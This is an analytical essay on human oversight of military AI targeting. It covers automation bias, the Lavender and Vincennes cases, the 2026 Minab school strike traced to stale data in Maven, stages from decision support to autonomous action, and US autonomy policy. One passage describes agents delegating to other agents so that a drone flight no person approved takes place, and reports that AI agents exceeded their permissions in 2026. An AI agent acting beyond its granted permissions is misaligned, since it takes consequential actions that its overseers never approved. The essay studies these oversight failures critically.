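The figure of 20 seconds per name is plausible partly because the list was so long. Lavender recommended 37,000 people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which argues that such a list could be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the list in 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the review would take 12,333 hours, or about five working weeks for 60 officers. An army at war could probably spare that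 many, so if the checks were that short, it was largely because commanders wanted targets sooner or preferred to use their analysts elsewhere. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* names pressure to produce many targets as a likely reason for hurried reviews, along with automation bias and fatigue.

More time would have helped only if the officer had also checked something different. Confirming that a voice on the telephone is male can reveal that the system has marked a militant's wife by mistake, but no matter how long the officer listens, it can't reveal that the system has marked a policeman who has nothing to do with Hamas's armed wing.

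### When the reviewer shares the system's mistake

A simple formula shows how much depends on what a reviewer is able to detect. If a system makes *N* proposals, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, then

missed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a hypothetical AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, one wrong recommendation is approved. If they see only the data that misled the system, they may approve all ten. The reviewers may be just as careful in both cases, and their approval forms will look the same.

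Suppose an AI system makes ten wrong recommendations and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of such errors, so that one is expected to get through. A second reviewer who also catches 90 per cent, independently of the first, reduces the expected number to 0.1. But if both reviewers see the same faulty data, they may both approve all ten.

Reviewers can see some errors but not others. Suppose eight of the ten wrong proposals contain a visible mistake, such as a yellow box around a milk lorry, and the other two rest on a false database entry that the reviewers cannot check. If they catch 90 per cent of the visible mistakes, they miss 0.8 of those on average and both of the others, or 2.8 in total. If the headquarters gave them more time and this raised the detection rate for visible mistakes to 95 per cent, the total would fall to 2.4. If it instead gave them an independent source that exposed half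 of the false entries, the total would fall to 1.8.

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors when a system improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves a system's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch only 70 per cent of the errors instead of 90. The number of missed errors per 1,000 proposals then rises from two to three.

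Commanders may not know which information came from a machine. A former senior military official said in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald that reports to senior leaders in Israel did not indicate whether human analysts or AI systems had produced the intelligence. According to the investigation, an internal audit also found that some systems for processing Arabic misunderstood slang. A commander who reads only the finished report can't correct a misunderstood word, and he has little reason to ask for the original if he doesn't know software was involved.

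The formula doesn't cover omission errors, because a launcher or a peace offer that the system left out isn't among the *N* proposals.

### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

Reviewers can also do harm by disregarding a system that is right. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian boats in the Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification.

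*The Fog of War*, a history from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, says Aegis detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off. But the ship also picked up a military signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airport, and an operator wrongly attached it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft could send both kinds of signal. The crew therefore combined two real signals into a false picture and discounted the evidence against it, rather than simply overruling the machine.

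They also misread the radar data and gave the captain, Will Rogers, faulty information, according to leaked investigation findings reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The ship's system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was descending, and Rogers approved the launch based on their reports.

Fifteen years later, in 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to errors in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly to the practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. A general instruction to trust the system more would have been very bad advice for the Patriot crews, though it would have helped on the *Vincennes*.

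For the same reason, a high detection rate doesn't make someone a good reviewer, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. In the illustrative example, ten of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and 990 are sound. If reviewers catch nine of the ten and also refuse 5 per cent of the sound ones, they make about 59 refusals, about 50 of them mistaken. An inspector who saw only the refusals might be impressed by the reviewers' independence. But a commander who lost 50 sound proposals might order them to refuse less, which would probably lower the detection rate as well.

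### How far training and design can help

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, which gives some reason for optimism. All cadets learn about AI and practise making decisions with serious consequences, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helps, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets who volunteered for the study may have been more conscientious than the rest. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict fewer errors once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to, so if the training does help, the useful part may have little to do with AI.

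Cadets also relied more on advisers described as well tested. Across AI and human advisers, they changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. In the experiment, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, though the cadets could not have known this. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust, and in real life it would be sensible to rely more on a well-tested system. A buyer who shows users a system's test record will probably change how much they rely on it, but a supplier's exaggerated claim could have the same effect.

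Shaw and Nave have stronger evidence that people can improve, because they assigned participants to conditions at random. In their third experiment, one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They were also slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

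Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In the study described by The Next Web, payment raised accuracy only from 9 to 16 per cent, which may mean that feedback matters more, though the two studies used different tasks and models. Feedback is hard to provide in a crisis, because analysts don't find out within seconds that a launcher was a decoy. An exercise with known mistakes placed among the proposals could provide it beforehand.

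Screen design may also help. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph of reasons under each option could therefore make a reviewer less careful, because she may mistake the reasons for evidence.

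The difference between the aircraft and chatbot experiments suggests another design, in which the analyst records her own view before the system shows its recommendation. Neither experiment tested this directly. It would take up some of the time that armed forces buy these systems to save, so a headquarters could limit it to irreversible decisions. It would also let the watch officer see where the analyst and the system disagreed before either influenced the other.

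None of these measures corrects false data, such as a picture of a decoy or an outdated entry like the one that apparently led to the Minab school strike. Training helps against such errors only if it leads the analyst to consult a source the system doesn't use, and if her superiors delay the strike until she has an answer.

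## How the checks failed before the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Classes were in session, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and the American target database still listed the building as an IRGC facility.

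Although a careful reviewer can approve an outdated entry in good faith, several people and offices had a chance to discover that this one was outdated. Seven years before the strike, an analyst noticed that the site had changed.

### What is public and what unnamed officials say

Commercial satellite images show the school and the walls that separated it from the base. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. Officials have said little more on the record. Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. A UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

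Almost everything published about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) reported in March on a preliminary military inquiry that pointed to American responsibility. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and on more than two dozen other people who explained procedures and background. In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites three of the network's own sources on how the inquiry was handled.

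According to all these accounts, the data were outdated, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the reporters spoke to the same few officials. The sources may also want to avoid blame. An officer at Central Command may prefer to fault a database that another agency maintains, and an analyst at that agency may prefer to say the officers were in a hurry.

### How many people died

Reported death tolls range from "more than 150" to 182. The lower counts come from Bloomberg, Drop Site (a news site whose reporter described its findings in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026)) and Airwars (2026). The higher counts come mostly from Iranian officials and state media, as relayed by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, by Human Rights Watch (2026) and by Cohen.

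| Killed | Children among them | Origin of the count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Not stated | Bloomberg |
| At least 156 | 120 | Drop Site's interviews and reporting | WBOI |
| At least 157 | "The vast majority" | Airwars' own assessment | Airwars |
| At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 | UN and Iranian officials | Livingstone |
| At least 175 | Not given | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |
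| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media | Cohen |

The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children. Someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children and then added 14 adults to it, which would explain why the state media figure for children is so far above the 120 or so that Bloomberg and Drop Site give. The lower counts seem safer to use, though the disaster is about the same size by any of them.

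### The building changed and the label didn't

Livingstone reports that Amnesty International dated the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school also had its own entrances, according to Bloomberg, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An analyst could have found out more without secret intelligence because, as Newser recounts, the school had dozens of photographs of its pupils online and appeared in Iranian business listings.

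The first check was to keep the database entry up to date. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, passed the building to Central Command coded as a military target. It isn't publicly known why the agency never corrected the entry, but neglect is plausible. Nobody can revisit thousands of entries every year, and in peacetime such an error causes no trouble that would draw attention to it.

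In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The analyst had done the hard part of the check, but the clerical step of getting the remarks to the people who chose targets failed. Published accounts don't reveal whether the analyst realised that the building was a school, or could have changed the database entry. It is also unclear whether the remarks were in any of the more than 150 data inputs that feed Maven. If they were, staff at Central Command could in principle have found them, but only by searching for them.

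The satellite picture that targeting staff later used was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Free Press Journal. But a seven-year-old picture would date from 2019, and the football pitch and painted walls were already visible from space in 2018. The picture may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings. The school may also have been in the picture, and people who expected a naval building saw one, in which case a newer picture might not have helped.

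Zee News reports that officials reviewed the building again in the following years without updating the main database. It attributes this only to "reporting on the investigation" and doesn't say who did the reviews or when, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, a likely explanation is that the reviewers started from the existing label, looked for evidence against it, and had no access to the 2019 note.

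### A thousand targets for the first day

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on their list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

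People such as intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then normally have a chance to object, but many of them have to judge a target by its description. A lawyer who reads "IRGC naval facility" will advise, correctly, that a naval facility is a lawful target. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators reviewed databases, messages and computer logs and found that the people involved had been highly confident that the label was right. They may have been so confident because each of them could see that colleagues had already accepted it.

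Bloomberg's sources also say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work includes judging how proposed targets fit the aims of the operation, and it is a different task from verifying the school. More hours on that task alone wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because destroying a real IRGC naval building would have fitted the aims very well. A slower process might still have helped by accident, since the longer people spend with a file, the more likely it is that one of them opens a recent picture.

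Human reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a further review by computer-vision software, which can compare satellite images taken at different times. Such software should be good at finding a new wall, but under this practice it runs only after a person has become suspicious, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to be. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison at Minab. If the software compared images of every target by default, the check would no longer depend on a reviewer's suspicion, but it would also produce many alerts about new sheds and car parks.

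### The alarm that staff expected from Maven

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why they expected this. When Maven raised no alarm, these staff did not look for newer information, which was an omission error. To avoid it, they would have had to know which problems Maven did not check for. Accepting the recommended target was also a commission error.

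The absence of an alarm is informative only if the system would have raised one about a real problem. Suppose 10 entries on a list of 1,000 targets, or 1 per cent, are out of date. If software catches 90 per cent of those and gives no false alarms, about one outdated entry goes undetected, and an entry without an alarm has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for outdated entries, all ten go undetected and the chance is still 1 per cent. An entry without an alarm looks the same on the screen in both cases.

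CNN's sources, however, say that critical databases did contain warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the alerts covered the school, the commanders overrode an alarm, so their mistake was not an omission error. It would be closer to algorithm aversion, although the motive was apparently haste, not distrust.

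Both accounts could be true. The published reports don't identify the platform with the warnings as Maven, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have been the people who later waited for Maven to display one. If a warning disappeared from the file after a commander dismissed it, anyone who checked the entry later would have seen no sign of a problem.

The number of targets that carried a warning also matters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries were old enough to trigger one, and ten of those 600 described buildings that had since changed use. Only one warning in 60 would then indicate a real mistake, and a commander who had dismissed many of them without harm might well dismiss the next. But analysts could still check all 600 against recent satellite pictures. At ten minutes per entry, this would take 100 staff-hours, or one working day for about a dozen analysts.

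### The civilian-harm team

The staff responsible for checking who used the building never reviewed it. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams at the Pentagon to prevent civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them. According to Bloomberg, he cut a number of teams by roughly 90 per cent, to a total of fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. The officials attribute the missing review partly to these cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory.

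As Bloomberg acknowledges, a review might not have saved the school. Review teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, and someone looking for civilians in that part of Minab would have had a fair chance of finding the school's photographs, which an officer who only wants to confirm the location of a naval building has no reason to look for.

By February, though, one person could not have done this for the whole list. At 15 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three weeks of twelve-hour days. The earlier team of ten could have finished in 25 hours each. The cuts had made a full review at short notice practically impossible without outside help, even if commanders had asked for one.

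### Palantir's reply and the new tools

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. No published account describes a malfunction. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government retains primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven, which gives some support to the company's claim about responsibility. But they added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

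Software that works exactly as specified can still mislead people who think it does more, and an officer preparing strikes is unlikely to have read the specifications in the contract. Palantir was fairly well placed to notice the misunderstanding, because some of its employees, including former senior military officials, work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. It is not publicly known whether any of them did.

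After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell how many errors they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

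The additions suggest that automated checks of this kind were feasible, though they don't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier. Some staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already ran such checks. Now that staff have good reason to expect them, they could become even less inclined to look for themselves. The new functions also won't find a note like the one from 2019 if it is in a system they can't search.

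### Bad data, AI's speed or decisions by commanders

Without Maven, the school would still have been in the database as a naval building. In March, less than two weeks after the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a human mistake of a kind common in wartime. This is consistent with what officials later told Bloomberg about overreliance on AI, because people can rely too much on software that works properly.

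A precedent dates from May 1999, long before Maven, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left years earlier. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

Still, a wrong entry explains only how the school got onto the list. Any database of thousands of buildings will contain some errors, which is a large part of why militaries check targets again before a strike.

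The case against AI's speed depends on what Central Command would have done without Maven. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, an older process might have struck about 100 of the 1,000 targets that day. A target picked at random would then have had a one-in-ten chance of being hit. The Minab site's chance was presumably higher, because the IRGC's navy was a priority. But even a short delay might have saved most of the children, since the school would probably have closed once the war began.

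The site was on a target list that Central Command had maintained for a long time, according to Newser, so software had not found it in a hurry. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished planned targets from those that come up in an emergency. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she told Bloomberg, according to The Free Press Journal. Iran had not forced the United States to start the war that morning. People chose the schedule, though Maven may have made it feasible.

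If CNN's sources are right, commanders had been told their intelligence was old and could have re-checked it or struck fewer targets, but did neither. If Bloomberg's sources are right, someone also decided to plan the attack without the civilian-harm team. Staffing and command are a weaker explanation for the period before 2026, because the label went uncorrected then too, including in years when the civilian-harm teams were well staffed. Those teams may, however, have had no occasion to examine Minab before anyone planned to bomb it.

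On present evidence, the school was most likely hit because of faulty data that commanders could have corrected but didn't. AI seems to have played a smaller part, by making a very fast schedule possible and by giving some staff the impression that software was checking the data. No published account suggests that a model mistook the school for a naval building. This assessment could change, because much of the case against the commanders rests on a few anonymous sources.

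### What the unreleased report could settle

Some of the records that would separate these explanations probably exist already, while others would take new work:

- **The history of the entry.** If Minab was on Central Command's list before Maven arrived there, AI did not put it there. Time stamps could also show when a person last verified the entry.
- **The log of warnings.** A specific alert about the Minab site, dismissed by a named commander, would be strong evidence of a command failure. A standing notice that the whole database was old would be weaker evidence.
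- **A re-check of the other targets from the first day.** If outdated entries are just as common among targets that staff prepared slowly as among those they prepared in the final rush, the data are the main problem. If the errors cluster in the rush, speed mattered more.
- **A blind test of civilian-harm reviews.** Former team members could review old target files, some of them known to be wrong, using only information available before the war. Minab is now too famous to include. If they caught most of the errors, the cuts probably mattered a great deal.

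The Pentagon has been slow to examine the strike even for its own use. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reports that as of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA typically reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources also say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

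The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. In October advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No official version seems to have appeared by early December. Democrats will be able to launch investigations when they take control of Congress in January, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary*.

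Congress may also use the annual defence bill to obtain the final report of the Pentagon's investigation. The bill was still under negotiation in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House's draft would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. But in October the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days don't begin until it says the investigation is complete.

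## When a system moves from advising to acting

People approved the Minab target at several stages, though some of them relied on checks that the software was not making. A headquarters can also gradually hand these approval stages over to software.

### Six steps from a summary to a strike

Suppose the headquarters in the earlier example of the three launchers on the northern shore gives its system one more task every few months. The last column shows which of the four conditions of oversight weakens most at each step.

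| The system | With the launchers | What a person still decides | Condition that suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Reports that three launchers have moved | What this means and what to do | Independent information |
| Ranks | Puts the launchers above 40 other reports | Which reports to act on | Independent information |
| Recommends | Proposes a drone strike on one launcher | Whether to accept the proposal | Competence |
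| Prepares the order | Writes the order, with route and weapon | Whether to send it | Authority to refuse |
| Acts unless someone stops it | Sends the order after 60 seconds | Whether to cancel it | Time |
| Acts within standing permission | Attacks any launcher in a marked area that raises its missile | The rule, weeks earlier | Authority over the single strike |

An analyst who reads a ranked summary may never scroll down to the report of a scheduled exercise that explains why the launchers moved. Competence also fades, though more slowly, because officers who choose among finished options get little practice at working out their own. They will need that practice when all the options they are given are bad.

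Once the system prepares the order, the officer still has the formal right to refuse, but refusing is harder. The drone is already overhead, staff have reserved the weapon, and a refusal makes several colleagues start over.

At the fifth step, she only supervises, so the strike goes ahead if she says nothing. If three orders arrive together, each with a 60-second countdown, she has 20 seconds for each, and a phone call from her superior could take up all of that time.

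At the sixth step, the commander sets a rule instead of deciding on each strike, much as a trading firm sets limits for its software, and he may be asleep when the system applies it. This can be more careful than approving strikes one at a time. If planners and lawyers spend ten hours on a rule that the system uses 200 times, that averages three minutes of thought per strike, which is more than a hurried approver might give it. But they can plan only for circumstances they foresee, and the officer who knows that one garrison moves its launchers every spring for a parade may not have been consulted. A mistake in the rule also repeats every time the circumstances recur, until somebody notices.

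Monitoring must therefore provide much of the oversight that approval provided before. US government auditors asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may still change. Military Times reported that the auditors also found 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI unfinished in April 2026.

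### How approval can fade without a formal decision

A headquarters can reach the later steps without anyone authorizing them in writing. One way is to make refusing harder than approving. An example, though it concerns equipment and not strikes, is the memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Officials must also reuse clearances that another service has given, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

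The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, and silence doesn't count as approval. If an office fails to answer within 30 days, the only consequence is that its delay is reported to Hegseth's staff. There is also a good reason to hurry, because a base that waits a year for a counter-drone weapon is in danger all year. But the same arrangement would be worrying on a targeting screen. If approving a proposal takes one click and rejecting it takes a signed paragraph, officers will probably approve more proposals even if the proposals are no better.

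Bundling has a similar effect. Suppose an officer has to approve or reject a package of 40 linked actions, mostly fuel, routes and radio frequencies, with one strike among them. If each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the package has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. If she rejects the package because of the strike, she also loses the other 39 actions, which may be sound.

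When agents pass tasks to other agents, they can take an action that no person approved. Suppose the officer asks an agent to find out whether the launchers are loaded. It hands the task to a second agent that manages drone flights, which sends a drone over the other country's coast. Each agent had permission for its own part, but the officer never approved the flight, which the other navy sees as an intrusion. An agent may also exceed its permissions, and in 2026 AI developers reported cases in which their own agents had done so.

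An option that the system discards before anyone sees it is the hardest case to notice. Perhaps the best response to the launchers is to call the other navy, but the system can't propose that because nobody listed the telephone as an available asset. The officer can reject all three proposals, but she will get three more of the same kind. The log will show that she used her full power of approval, even though she never saw the option to call. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the more general point that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

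### What armed forces have announced and what they use

Public evidence of military agents consists largely of plans and demonstrations, which are easy to mistake for systems in use.

| Programme | Status in early December 2026 | Furthest step with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's weapon rankings and strike plans | In operational use | Prepares a plan for approval |
| Agents inside Maven | On offer, with published demonstrations | Recommends |
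| Agent Network (US) | Announced in January 2026 | None |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (US) | Announced in September 2026, due by October 2027 | None |
| Delta (Ukraine) | In operational use | Summarises and analyses live video |
| Glaz/Groza (Russia) | In use by drone units | Unclear |
| Svod (Russia) | Under construction | Unclear |

Palantir's documents describe a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives AI assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools. CSIS recounts an example the company published in March 2026, in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The example shows that the software can do this, but not whether any headquarters relied on it in Iran.

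Agent Network goes much further on paper. It is one of seven projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The project is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That phrase covers all six steps of the kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. The published text does not specify which steps, if any, require a person's approval. Users were due to give a first demonstration by 9 July, but no public account seems to report whether they did.

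The rest of the strategy shows the pressure on such a project. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and orders monthly reports on how fast the projects deploy their systems. An officer who has learned over several months where a model tends to go wrong may have to start again with its successor.

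The Autonomous Warfare Command is even further from operation. On 30 September, Hegseth announced the command, which would provide drones and other autonomous systems to all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. About two months later, a memo set deadlines for establishing it, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials are to propose a leader by early January 2027 and establish the command by October, but its support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

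Ukraine has more experience with software that coordinates large numbers of drones. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers, and it now also keeps drones out of each other's way and helps tell friend from foe. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that a strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people on either side, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies that fly hundreds of thousands of drones a month have an incentive to reduce that number.

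Claims that Russia has already removed the operator warrant some caution. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous, but also writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than autonomy from start to finish. Sources on China disagree about much more basic facts. Two experts told Euronews in March 2026 that no public information showed China had integrated AI into its military at all, which contradicts RUSI's account of Chinese targeting.

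### Why decision support can fall outside Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but bans no type of weapon, as an official emphasised to Breaking Defense when it came out.

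The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and includes weapons that an operator can override. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review but must still pass rigorous testing. Software may find possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

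"These three launchers" would be a specific group in this sense, but "any launcher of this type" would not. A drone with the standing permission in the first table would therefore count as autonomous and normally need senior review, as would a drone that attacked a target it had selected itself after a 60-second countdown. The directive draws a fairly clear line between the fourth step and the fifth.

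Decision support such as Maven doesn't count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, which covers only weapon systems. Maven is software on a screen. Even if lawyers treated it as part of a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous as long as a person selected each target. The directive sets no minimum for how much time or information that person must have.

The exclusion also means that software recommending where to send an armed drone is exempt from some useful requirements that apply to the drone itself. Weapons covered by the directive must rely on data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and their screens must clearly show what the system does and what the operator has to do. A similar rule for decision-support software might have helped the Central Command staff who wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

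CSIS proposes to close the gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands other weapons. This would cover a program that sends orders to drones by itself, but not Maven as long as an officer clicks on each target, however little she knows about it. In another passage, CSIS wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much broader definition that might cover an agent whose summary leads to a strike. CSIS also urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, so the paper isn't mainly a plea for restraint.

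On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December. Just Security argues that the definitions need tightening because people routinely use terms such as "semi-autonomous weapon" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

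The order could lead to looser rules or to better ones. Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system that acts within standing permission could meet this definition without anyone approving individual strikes. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego warned that such a revision would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

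The Pentagon can also set the directive aside without revising it. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The January strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. That might include parts of the directive, though nothing public suggests that the board has waived any of them.

### Missile defence and the Patriot deaths

The case for letting a machine act is strongest when a person would be too slow. Suppose a missile comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from the warship in the strait, travelling at 300 metres per second. The crew has 83 seconds before it hits, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. If eight missiles arrive together, a crew that decides on each one separately may lose the ship. The directive therefore doesn't require senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases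 against such attacks, provided they engage only equipment, not people.

The Patriot air-defence system showed both sides of this trade-off in Iraq in 2003. It engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But in the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In one case, the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the battery shot it down. Another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

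In the first accident, a person approved the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little information from outside the battery. In the second, according to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, the crew meant only to ready their launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Turning off automatic mode would probably have saved the American pilot, but not the two British airmen, because a person had approved that shot without enough time or independent information.

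Two of the eleven Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities for a mistake. The error rate per opportunity was tiny, but real targets were also rare, as with the launchers among the lorries, so two mistakes were enough to make up 18 per cent of engagements.

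Limiting attacks to materiel would not have prevented either accident, because both batteries mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile. Such a limit is only as reliable as the identification of targets.

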